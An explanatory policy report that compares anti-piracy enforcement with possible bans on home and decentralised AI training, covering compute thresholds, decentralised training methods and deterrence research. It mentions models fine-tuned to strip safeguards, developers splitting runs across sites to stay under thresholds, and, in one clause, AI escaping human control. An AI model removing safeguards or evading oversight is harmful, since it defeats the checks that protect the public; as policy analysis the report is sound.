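# What anti-piracy enforcement shows about restricting AI training and fine-tuning by individuals and small groups

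## File-sharing, model training and why they are compared

Online piracy is the copying and sharing of music, films, books and software over the internet without the copyright holder's permission. It became a mass activity with Napster, a music-sharing program that appeared in 1999, and copyright holders and governments have been trying to suppress it ever since. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would give governments a seemingly similar task by forbidding individuals and small groups, as well as large companies, to train or modify capable AI models without permission. Economists have measured the effects of anti-piracy enforcement in some detail. No comparable measurements exist for training models at home, so the piracy record is worth examining.

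### How file-sharing works

In peer-to-peer file-sharing, users' computers send files to one another instead of fetching them from a company's server. Napster was only partly peer-to-peer. According to *Resistant protocols* (2018), the program sent each user's list of music files to Napster's servers, which handled searches and returned only files belonging to users who were online at the time. The song then travelled directly between users' PCs. The central list made Napster pleasant to use, but it also gave copyright holders one company to sue.

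Later systems relied less on central servers. BitTorrent, which spread from 2003, breaks a file into pieces, and anyone who downloads the file also uploads pieces of it to others, as Smith (2025) explained in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee. Someone who only wants to watch a film therefore usually distributes it too. Everyone exchanging a file can see the others' internet addresses, so an investigator can join the group and record them.

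Much piracy now runs through websites instead. A cyberlocker is a server that stores files for others to download. A streaming site plays the film in the browser, so the viewer doesn't have to keep a copy or upload anything. A link site lists where to find films but doesn't store them. The Pirate Bay, the best-known BitTorrent index, works in much the same way. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) emphasizes this difference. Closing a cyberlocker takes its copies off the internet, whereas closing a link site removes one convenient way to find copies that are still online.

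An internet provider carries all of this traffic over a connection it sells, and gives that connection an IP address, the number to which other computers send data. The provider usually also looks up a website's IP address when a customer types in its name. Site blocking commonly means that the provider stops looking up the name, while the site itself stays online.

An IP address shows which provider serves a connection and roughly where the connection is. To get a name, a copyright holder who has logged an address also needs the exact time and the provider's records. These identify the person who pays the bill, but not who was using the connection. Everyone in a family, shared flat or café may use one address, providers reassign addresses, and some put many customers behind a single one. If a customer uses a virtual private network (VPN), a service that relays traffic, other people see the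 VPN's address instead.

### Whom copyright holders pursued

The campaigns overlapped, but copyright holders pursued their targets in a recognisable order. They began with the companies behind file-sharing software, and Napster had to shut down after a US appeals court ruled against it, as Pritt (2025) told the same Senate committee. From 2003 the American record industry sued thousands of individual users. Copyright holders and some governments then pressed internet providers to warn or disconnect customers who kept sharing files, most famously under a French law of 2009. The latest targets have been websites. Police sometimes close them by seizing the servers, but more often courts order internet providers to block them.

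This sequence resulted partly from technology and partly from politics. ICLE's *Site Blocking and Incentive-Compatible Solutions to Illicit Online Activity*, a white paper from a law-and-economics think tank, recounts how decentralised networks such as Kazaa and BitTorrent replaced Napster and complicated enforcement. Danaher and colleagues report that enforcers turned to sites and networks because action against users is costly and often brings bad publicity.

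Pritt adds that legal music services multiplied almost as soon as Napster closed, first iTunes and later streaming services such as Spotify. Enforcement and cheap legal alternatives arrived over the same years, so a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects.

### How people train models

A trained AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. Pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, sets the weights by running a very large amount of data through the model and adjusting them a little at a time. Fine-tuning then changes the finished weights using a much smaller dataset. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) gives the example of someone who gathers a dataset reflecting particular views and updates the weights until the model is more likely to produce matching text. Fine-tuning can be very cheap because somebody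 else has already paid for the pre-training, and a hobbyist can fine-tune a small model on one gaming graphics card.

To do that, the hobbyist needs the weights. Many developers keep theirs on their own servers and sell access, but developers of open-weight models publish them for anyone to download, alter and run. One such model is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. According to ICLE's *Open Models, Closed Minds*, even sceptical observers put it about level with the best public models from earlier that year. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports over 3 million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

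The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall all the copies. A developer that hosts its own model can monitor how customers use it, cut someone off or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer has none of these powers over a downloaded copy, whose holder can fine-tune it, remove its safety features and pass it on without the developer knowing.

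Regulators who want to single out the most capable models usually look at the size of the training run. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb multiplies six operations by the number of weights and by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. INTELLECT-1, a model from the start-up Prime Intellect, has 10 billion weights and learned from 1 trillion tokens, which gives

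6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty or ban applies. The EU's AI Act, for example, has one at 10²⁵ FLOP. Such thresholds are based on the assumption, stated in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), that the amount of computation is a rough proxy for what the model can do.

### Training in more than one place

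Large training runs have traditionally taken place in a single data centre because the chips must constantly exchange results over very fast links. The same method would be far too slow over ordinary internet connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* (2025) gives the example of a model with 671 billion weights and a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Each round of updates would take about eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years.

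Newer methods let each site train alone for many steps before it exchanges results with the others. With one method, DiLoCo, sites can train for up to 500 steps between exchanges, which cuts traffic about 500-fold with only a small loss in model quality. The loss grows as more sites join.

Kryś and colleagues ask policymakers to distinguish two uses of these methods that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation runs a single training job across several distant sites of its own choosing, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many parties contribute computers over the internet and no single party owns the hardware, as with INTELLECT-1. A regulator who objects to a distributed run can contact the company running it. Decentralised training could in time leave regulators with nobody to contact, but INTELLECT-1 had a company behind it, and Kryś and colleagues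 found in 2025 that no project had yet become fully decentralised.

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised pre-training runs used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, still about a thousand times less than the largest models of the time. Decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest centralised runs, but Epoch AI doubted that they would catch up this decade because volunteers and small firms would struggle to gather enough chips. To gauge what volunteers can do, it used Folding@home, a project in which people lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, that network could in principle have delivered about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the scale of GPT-4. Protein simulation is a different sort of computation from training, so this figure indicates little more than the order of magnitude.

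### The comparison and its limits

File-sharing and model training are compared because many people can share a film or fine-tune a model in private, on ordinary equipment, and copying the result costs almost nothing. The similarity is strongest for fine-tuning an open-weight model and weakest for pre-training a large one. But even an expensive model becomes an ordinary file once somebody posts its weights, and people can then share it as they share films.

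Few authors have developed the comparison. Most writing that mentions piracy and AI together is about whether AI companies may train on pirated books and films, which was the subject of Smith's and Pritt's testimony. Techdirt's *How The Spread Of Local AI Models Makes Copyright Enforcement Harder* (2026) comes a little closer. Its author, Glyn Moody, argues that the EU's 2019 copyright directive was based on the assumption that governments could hold a few large platforms responsible, and that this assumption fails when people run models on their own computers. But he is concerned with enforcing copyright and does not discuss a ban on training.

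The most direct comparison is in *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, by the security engineer Alec Muffett. He compares the effort to keep model weights secret with three earlier attempts at control, those over the source code of the Unix operating system, cryptography, and ripped music and films. He thinks all three failed and that this one will too. However, nearly all of his discussion is about Unix. Universities largely ignored the legal restrictions on its code, and Linux, a free rival, eventually made the secret hardly worth keeping. Film piracy is different because a pirated copy is the film people want, not a rival to it, so the Unix case is weak evidence about whether a government could stop people from copying or training.

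*The Coming War on General Computation* (Doctorow, 2011) argues more generally that attempts to ban particular programs tend towards surveillance and fail anyway. A car is still a car if legislators ban hands-free phones from it, but Doctorow says nobody knows how to build a general-purpose computer that runs every program except the forbidden one. The closest substitute is a computer with spyware that watches its owner. He called the fight over copyright a preview of larger ones to come. Although he was writing before the current AI boom, his argument fits fine-tuning at home well, since that is a program on a general-purpose machine, but it fits very large training runs badly because the hardware they need is scarce.

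The comparison with piracy can also support the opposite conclusion. An anonymous Hacker News commenter, trention, predicted that banned training would "become a lot like piracy", meaning that it would remain possible but most people in the West, and practically all businesses, would leave it alone. A forum comment is weak evidence, but this one shows that the two sides judge a ban by different standards. The commenter counts it as a success if most people don't bother to get round it, while Muffett and Doctorow count it as a failure if people can.

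*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) uses a precedent other than file-sharing. It compares open weights to encryption, which anyone can also copy as a file, and contrasts them with the centrifuges that enrich uranium. It concludes that governments should control computing hardware rather than the weights.

Hardware is the most obvious difference from piracy, since any computer can copy a song but serious training needs specialised chips. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), which proposes a way to train on consumer machines, acknowledges that computing power gives regulators a powerful lever because it is "detectable, excludable, quantifiable, and supply-chain concentrated", meaning that they can spot it, withhold it and count it, and that few firms supply it. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* adds that so few companies own large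 stocks of chips that a government could easily keep track of them. Mueller disagrees most strongly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports his view that AI computing is "just distributed computing", and that governing it would take total control of distributed computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's thousandfold gap supports the first view for the largest models, but Mueller's is much more accurate for fine-tuning on a gaming card.

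Training at home is also harder to detect than sharing files over BitTorrent. A file-sharer uploads to strangers, any of whom may be an investigator, while someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model on their own computer doesn't have to send anything to anyone.

File-sharing and model training also differ in the kind of harm they might cause. The harm from piracy is the sum of many small losses. Danaher and colleagues cite a 50% fall in worldwide revenue from recorded music in the ten years after Napster appeared. A measure that prevents some of those losses is worth something even if most copying continues. People who want to restrict training worry about models that could help someone carry out a serious attack, or that could escape human control. If one such model in the wrong hands is enough to cause serious harm, a rule that stops nine people out of ten may achieve very little. If the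 danger grows with the number of people who have the model, the same rule could be well worth having.

### How researchers measure the effect of enforcement

Many studies of anti-piracy enforcement use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a country starts sending warnings to file-sharers and music sales there rise by 10% over the next year. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, so the researcher looks at a similar country without warnings. If sales there rise by 4% over the same period, the researcher subtracts that from the 10% and estimates that the warnings raised sales by about 6 percentage points.

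The main assumption is that, without the warnings, sales in the two countries would have grown at the same rate. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers usually check whether sales in the two countries moved together in the years before the policy. That supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. If a popular streaming service launched in the first country in the same year as the warnings, the 6 points would include its effect.

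Sometimes there is no unaffected group to compare with. In 2012, British courts ordered internet providers with 98% of the market to block The Pirate Bay. Danaher and colleagues therefore compared people by how heavily they had used the blocked sites beforehand. The block affected heavy users most and non-users not at all, so if blocking works, heavy users' behaviour should change the most. This comparison instead assumes that heavy and light users would have changed in the same way without the block.

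Either version needs something to measure before and after the policy. For piracy, researchers can use sales figures and browsing records. For open-weight models, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that it can be difficult to track even how widely people distribute and use them. A government that restricted home training might therefore have no baseline for measuring the result.

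## Defining what a rule on small-scale training would have to forbid

A government that wants to restrict small-scale training must first define it, and at least three activities could qualify. In home fine-tuning, one person downloads an open-weight model and trains it further on their own computer or a rented one. In decentralised pre-training, volunteers or small firms pool their machines over the internet to make a new model. A well-funded organisation may also spread a large training run over many small sites, perhaps because no single place has enough electricity or because it wants each site to look too small to concern a regulator.

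Home fine-tuning resembles file-sharing, but decentralised pre-training is more like running a file-sharing network, because somebody has to write the software, recruit participants and keep the run going. An organisation with expensive chips at dozens of sites has little in common with a file-sharer, and its operation looks small only to someone inspecting one site at a time. A single definition is unlikely to fit all three activities, and legislators have so far aimed theirs at large developers.

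### Thresholds in law and in a draft treaty

Existing laws set their compute thresholds far above anything a hobbyist could reach. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the main ones. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations and red-teaming (tests in which people try to make a model misbehave) for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It requires transparency and incident reports, forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, and allows penalties of up to $1 million.

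A US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 also set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, above which developers had to report a training run. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. A government can therefore set a lower threshold for a kind of model that it thinks could be dangerous even when small. None of these measures forbids anyone to train a model.

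*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any fine-tuning or other later training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. The draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is meant to stop progress towards AI that far exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks until developers can build it safely. Rahman, who works at the same institute, calls it the most restrictive proposal of its kind.

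A training run of more than 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site before it began. The government responsible would also have to submit the code and open the data to inspection. People could train whatever they liked below that threshold without telling anyone.

The treaty also limits hardware, measured against the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip that performs up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Any group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. The hardware limit supports the limits on computation because, as Scher and colleagues calculate, 16 H100s used efficiently would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴.

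Scher and colleagues chose 10²² FLOP partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. The draft sets a separate limit for existing models because many are already public. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and people can download many of them. Scher and colleagues think governments cannot stop people from using these models but can prevent large modifications. The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so enforcers do not have to prove intent.

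### How far home fine-tuning falls below the limits

Written as a formula, the rule of thumb for training computation is

C = 6ND,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. For each token, the model performs about two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction. It then needs about four more per weight to work out how each weight should change.

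Suppose someone fine-tunes a model with 8 billion weights on 100 million tokens, roughly the length of several hundred novels. The job takes

C = 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Chips never reach their top speed in practice. If one H100 runs at 40% of it, the job lasts

4.8 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (0.4 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 12,100 seconds,

or about 3.4 hours. That is some 20,000 times below the treaty's ban on fine-tuning and 2,000 times below the point at which a run needs approval. To reach even the approval line with the same model, this person would need about 200 billion tokens and almost ten months on the same chip. The strictest compute proposal in the literature would therefore leave home fine-tuning alone.

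A government could set a much lower threshold, but one of 10¹⁸ FLOP would cover a student's project and a small company that adapts a model to its own documents. The amount of computation also doesn't indicate what someone is trying to do. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024), an essay by an advocate of decentralised training, lists some popular uses of fine-tuning, including image generators for particular subjects, tools that sharpen pictures, voice cloning, the removal of political censorship, and small add-ons that change the safety behaviour the original developer chose. Only some of these worry regulators, but a person could do any of them with similar equipment.

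A rule that reached home fine-tuning would therefore have to forbid particular purposes or results, such as disabling a model's safeguards, or else require everyone to get a licence. Copyright law takes the first approach. A download is illegal because of which film it contains, whatever the size of the file, and an investigator can check by comparing the copy with the original. A fine-tuned model has no such original, so someone would have to test what it does, and the law would have to state how much dangerous help is too much. A licence requirement for all fine-tuning would be easier to define, but nearly everyone who broke it would be doing something harmless.

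### How groups train a model over slow connections

Decentralised pre-training comes much closer to the proposed limits. Newer runs not only exchange results less often but also compress what they send.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how this worked for a model with 72 billion weights, which the start-up Covenant AI trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant had a full copy of the model and trained it alone for 30 steps, about 20 minutes. It then calculated how far each weight had moved. From every block of 4,096 changes it sent only the 64 largest, using two bits for the size of each change and 12 bits for its position. That comes to

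64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits,

compared with 131,072 bits for the whole block at the usual 32 bits per number, a 146-fold reduction. The participant kept a record of what it had left out and added that to its next update, so small changes weren't lost for good. Everyone then averaged the updates and started the next round from the same weights.

The exchange took about 70 seconds per round over connections limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. The chips therefore spent 94.5% of their time training, compared with about 82% for INTELLECT-1.

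Consumer graphics cards also have too little memory to hold a full copy of a large model. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the start-up Pluralis got around this by dividing a model with 8.6 billion weights into seven consecutive stages and giving each machine one stage. Text passed from stage to stage over the internet, with the signal between stages compressed about a hundredfold. Machines that held the same stage occasionally averaged a small part of their weights in the background.

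Over 40 days, contributors supplied 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Machines joined the run 669 times and left it 607 times. The system still reached 63% of the efficiency of a conventional cluster of H100s, and the model learned almost as well as one trained centrally. This is the best evidence so far that people with ordinary hardware can pre-train a language model together.

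The draft treaty would also apply awkwardly to the training of Pluralis-8B. The model was trained on 500 billion tokens, which works out to about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. That is over the approval threshold, but the training ran on contributors' own machines, so inspectors would have had no training site to visit. The network's reported speed and efficiency imply a combined capacity of roughly 40 H100s. The treaty's definition of a cluster includes chips "networked to perform workloads together", so the contributors would apparently have needed to move their machines into a monitored facility.

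It is less clear whom a government would hold responsible. The treaty binds states, and each would have to decide in its own law whether only the organiser commits an offence or every contributor does too. A Pluralis contributor never has more than one stage of the model, unlike a BitTorrent user, who ends up with the whole film. For now the organiser is the obvious choice, since Pluralis ran the service that admitted machines to the network and hosted those that monitored the run and saved its progress.

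Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, needs even less communication between machines. The model writes many attempted answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Machines can generate answers separately and send them in. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train an existing model with 32 billion weights, and the machines generating answers used four times as much computation as those updating the weights. A limit on fine-tuning would have to state whether generating answers counts toward the limit. If it didn't count, the total for a run like this one would leave out about four-fifths of the computation.

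### How large the runs have become

The table compares several runs with the limits. The computation for Pluralis-8B and Marin comes from the 6ND formula.

| Run | Who supplied the chips | FLOP | Position under the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home fine-tuning example | One person | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | Below all of them |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Contributors with 330 machines, mostly consumer cards | 2.6 × 10²² | Treaty would require approval |
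| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Up to 14 sites, 112 H100s in all | 6 × 10²² | Treaty would require approval |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | About 17 contributors at a time, each with at least eight B200s | 4.8 × 10²³ | Treaty would require approval |
| Marin 535B (begun 2026) | A foundation's gift | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Treaty would ban it |
| Llama 3.1-405B (2024) | Meta, with 16,384 H100s | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Treaty would ban it; also above the EU threshold |

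Anyone could help train Covenant-72B, but a gaming computer was not powerful enough. Regular contributors each used eight B200s, a newer Nvidia chip about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so each had the equivalent of roughly 18 H100s. They would have needed to register under the treaty for that hardware alone, even without joining the network. A blockchain system also rewarded them financially for useful updates. Others may have gone further since the model appeared in March 2026. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April that the same network was planning a model with a trillion weights.

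On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023. INTELLECT-1 had scored 32.7%. In *ImportAI 449* (2026), Jack Clark wrote that people would have been pleased with a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but that it might seem old-fashioned in 2026. Anyone who wants a capable model can download a much better one, since the best open-weight models are months behind the leading closed ones. Kryś and colleagues point out that decentralised training would matter more if the companies that now publish their weights stopped doing so.

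A gift of chips can achieve more than a volunteer network. In September 2026, Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced an open research model to be trained on 18 trillion tokens with computing power from the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori. Only 23 billion of its 535 billion weights work on any one token, so the formula gives

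6 × (2.3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.8 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A regulator who mistakenly counted all the weights would get nearly 6 × 10²⁵ and place the model above the EU threshold. The correct figure is still above the level at which the treaty's ban applies, although the model's purpose is to let academics study how such a model develops.

### Whether decentralised runs will catch up

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest centralised training runs were a thousand times larger than decentralised ones. If both kept growing at their recent rates, the gap would close in about five and a half years. Decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, but they started from almost nothing, which makes fast growth easier. Covenant-72B falls within the range Epoch AI had already given for the largest decentralised runs of 2025, so it did not by itself keep up that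 pace.

Epoch AI judges that gathering enough chips is now a bigger obstacle to training across many sites than slow connections are. Slow connections still waste about a third of the computation when a run goes from one site to eight. If that pattern held, a run across 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a run at one site to get the same result.

Bitcoin's network suggests a much higher ceiling than Folding@home's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It contains about $30 billion of equipment, and the same sum spent on AI chips would pay for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough to compete with the largest models at the end of 2025. Bitcoin's machines can't train models, but they show how much hardware people will buy when a network pays them. Covenant-72B paid its contributors, whereas Folding@home relied on volunteers, so Bitcoin is the more relevant precedent if the rewards are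 large enough. However, nobody has yet shown that a collectively trained model can earn that much money.

Epoch AI concluded from these two cases that the networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold, which would sustain the recent trend for three to six years but probably not close the gap this decade.

Legal thresholds are fixed, though, so decentralised runs can pass them while remaining far behind the leading companies. Covenant-72B used about half the computation that the treaty would ban, a twentieth of the EU threshold and a two-hundredth of California's. If runs did grow 20-fold a year from there, they would pass the treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP within about three months, the EU's 10²⁵ in a year and California's 10²⁶ in under two years. Even at fivefold a year, they would reach the EU threshold in about two years.

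### The dispute over compute thresholds

The policy writer Dean Ball thinks thresholds of this kind will not last. He argued this in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, after the veto of SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers smaller and smaller developers, and legislators have to raise it to spare them. But developers also learn to do more with the same computation, so a higher threshold misses models as capable as those the original one covered. Ball's example is GPT-4, which he puts at 1.8 trillion weights. Eighteen months after its release, models with 8 billion weights matched it on key benchmarks.

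He adds that some models improve when they spend longer reasoning about a question, and a limit on training does not cover that computation. Decentralised training is another reason for his doubt, since a developer could split a run among several data centres and hide its full size from each. He thinks training on millions of personal devices is unlikely, but he fears that government attempts to control AI development will drive much of it underground, as the war on drugs did with drugs.

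Other researchers think decentralised training has changed less than this suggests. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the regulation of computing power, told Transformer in 2025 that such fears were overstated because only about a dozen companies owned enough computing power to train a leading model. Kryś and colleagues say the new methods let developers use scattered chips but don't reduce the number of chips required. The largest companies can also adopt any improvement that volunteers discover.

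One of Transformer's supporting arguments was that anybody who linked many small sites would have to lay large amounts of fibre-optic cable, which a government would notice. That argument has since weakened. Covenant-72B was trained over ordinary internet connections, and Rahman simulated a well-funded developer whose sites each stay under the treaty's hardware limit and have connections of 100 megabits per second. The simulated developer could exceed every threshold in law or in the draft treaty, with hardware costing from under $2 million for the treaty's threshold to $3.8 billion for California's. The estimates for the largest runs are uncertain because Rahman extrapolated from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model to networks with thousands of sites.

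How these findings affect a threshold depends on its purpose. If a government only wants to know which few companies are training the largest models, Heim and Pilz are probably right that it can find out, and Ball himself accepts thresholds as a temporary way to do that. Ball's argument about efficiency is a much stronger objection to a ban meant to keep a given capability out of everyone's hands, and it would hold even if nobody ever trained a model over the internet.

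Scher and colleagues accept that premise. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. They propose also restricting research into better training methods and letting the treaty's technical body lower the thresholds. But if the approval threshold fell threefold a year, it would cover the 3.4-hour fine-tuning job in about seven years. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and consider it morally undesirable to try.

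## Estimating how likely detection must be for a penalty to deter

A government that can't watch every home computer might still hope to catch a few people and punish them heavily enough to deter the rest. Whether this works depends on the chance that an offender is caught and the size of the penalty, which criminologists call certainty and severity.

### Becker's model

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary choice. People offend if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money legally. Take someone who is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about the average result. He gains G from the offence and has to pay a penalty F with probability p. On average he ends up with G − pF, so he offends if

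G > pF.

Suppose that a man could make $5,000 by selling an illegally fine-tuned model and that the fine is $100,000. He stops being tempted once the chance of detection reaches

5,000 ÷ 100,000 = 5%.

If the actual chance is 2%, the expected penalty is $2,000 and he goes ahead. Doubling the chance to 4% raises the expected penalty to $4,000, and so does doubling the fine to $200,000.

The two changes have the same effect in this model, but raising the fine is cheaper. Catching twice as many offenders takes more investigators and courts, whereas a legislature can double a fine by changing a number. Becker showed that if offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is to let the chance of punishment fall close to zero and raise the penalty to compensate. He thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the 18th and 19th centuries caught few criminals but punished them harshly.

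A larger fine can make up for a low chance of detection, which helps when regulators can see little of what people do at home, but only up to the amount the offender can pay. A $10 million fine would deter the man in the example even if the authorities caught only one offender in 2,000, provided he could pay it. If everything he owns is worth $20,000, any larger fine has the same effect on him as a $20,000 one, and the required chance of detection is 25%. A company can usually pay more, but the law may cap the penalty. The maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million, so the fine would not deter a risk-neutral company that expected to gain more than that from a violation, even if detection were certain.

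People who aren't risk-neutral respond differently to certainty and severity. A 5% chance of a $100,000 fine and a 50% chance of a $10,000 fine both cost $5,000 on average, but people who dislike risk fear the $100,000 fine more, and people who like risk fear it less. Becker knew that people with experience of the courts generally thought certainty mattered more than severity. In his model, this is true only if offenders like risk, so he inferred that they do.

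### Evidence from sentencing and policing

Later research has mostly supported the view of people with experience of the courts. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Nagin finds the evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime far more convincing and consistent than the evidence that its severity does.

Helland and Tabarrok's study of California's "three strikes" law is one of the few to find that longer sentences deter crime. The law threatens people with 25 years or more in prison for a third serious felony. Helland and Tabarrok compared people who had two convictions that counted as strikes with people who had one and had stood trial for another, but were convicted of an offence that didn't count. The group with two strikes had about 20% fewer arrests. However, Helland and Tabarrok calculated that the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the prevented crimes would have.

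Other increases in severity had no visible effect. In Richmond, Virginia, Project Exile sent felons who committed gun crimes to federal courts, where sentences were much longer. Raphael and Ludwig compared adult with juvenile arrests for homicide, and Richmond with cities that had similar trends. They found no sign that the threat of longer sentences had deterred anyone. Lee and McCrary examined criminal records in Florida, where penalties rise sharply at 18, and detected no drop in offending when people reached that age.

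The main evidence on certainty comes from changes in policing. Sherman and Weisburd ran a randomised experiment in which some high-crime places received, on average, twice as much police patrol as others. Total calls about crime fell by between 6% and 13%. Klick and Tabarrok studied the Mall in Washington, D.C., where police presence reportedly rose by half during terrorism alerts. Crime fell during the alerts, and because the alerts were unrelated to ordinary crime, this was close to an experiment.

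In percentage terms, doubling patrols achieved no more than the threat of a third strike. Nagin bases his conclusion instead on how consistent the findings are and how severe the threatened punishment had to be. Studies of police presence regularly find less crime, while three of the five imprisonment studies he trusts most found no effect, and California had to threaten people with decades in prison to get its 20% reduction. These results can't be converted into a required detection rate, because the police studies measure the number of police in a place, not the chance of arrest.

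Older studies estimated the chance of punishment by dividing prison admissions by recorded crimes, and found that states with a higher ratio had less crime. Durlauf and Nagin (2009), in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, explain that errors in counting crimes can produce this pattern alone. If a state fails to record half its crimes, its crime rate appears half as high and its punishment rate twice as high, so punishment seems to deter crime even if it doesn't. A study of a training ban could easily make the same mistake, because most violations at home would never be recorded. Durlauf and Nagin also describe their conclusions about the certainty and severity of punishment as tentative.

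### Which part of certainty matters

The chance of punishment is really a product of several chances. Suppose that investigators identify 20% of the people who break a training rule, prosecutors charge half of those, and courts convict half of the people charged. The overall chance is

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5%.

In Becker's model, doubling the chance of apprehension, conviction or imprisonment would have the same effect. Nagin argues that the evidence supports a narrower claim, that a higher chance of apprehension deters, because nearly all of it concerns apprehension. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which draws on his work, states that there is no evidence of greater deterrence when conviction or imprisonment becomes more likely. A government applying this to AI training would spend its money on identifying violators rather than on mandatory penalties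 for those it had identified.

Nagin's explanation is that arrest itself harms a person, whatever a court later decides. Family and friends disapprove, and the person may lose a job or social standing. But detection still has to lead to something unpleasant. In a randomised trial of ways to collect unpaid court fines, Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski found that many people paid when they faced imminent jail, even for a short time, an effect they called "the miracle of the cells".

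### Delay and perceived risk

Punishment usually comes long after the offence, and people tend to care less about distant events. Someone who discounts the future at 30% a year treats a penalty five years away as if it were

1 ÷ 1.3⁵ ≈ 27%

of its real size. A $100,000 fine then counts for about $27,000, and the chance of detection needed to deter the man in the example rises from 5% to nearly 19%.

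Discounting also makes long prison sentences deter less than their length suggests. At the same rate, the last five years of a ten-year sentence count for only 27% as much as the first five. Doubling a five-year sentence therefore makes the threat 27% larger, whereas doubling the chance of receiving it makes the threat twice as large. This could explain why longer sentences deter so little, without Becker's assumption that offenders enjoy risk.

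Hawken and Kleiman (2009), in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*, add that crime attracts reckless and impulsive people, who give especially little thought to punishments that are unlikely and far off. However, there is little direct evidence on how the speed of punishment affects deterrence. Nagin notes that few researchers have studied it, and that although everyone would rather pay a fine later, some people may prefer to get a prison sentence over with.

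A penalty can also fail because people don't know about it. According to the National Institute of Justice, criminals know little about the punishments for particular crimes, so many won't notice when a legislature doubles one. In the review *Perceptual Deterrence*, Yale psychologist Tyler (2024) concludes that people are influenced most by the risk they perceive, which is often very different from the actual risk. He ranks perceived certainty as the most important part of a threat, then speed, then severity.

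The p in Becker's formula should therefore be the offender's own estimate of the chance of detection. The fine deters the man in the example if he believes that chance is 10%, but not if he believes it is 1%, whatever the real figure. Tyler says that enforcement relies heavily on people overestimating their risk, which gives governments a reason to publicise enforcement. One publicity campaign about a crackdown on drink-driving reduced offences, but people gradually realised that the police still caught very few drivers, and offending returned to its earlier level. People who fine-tune models often discuss it online, so they might realise even sooner that the risk had been exaggerated.

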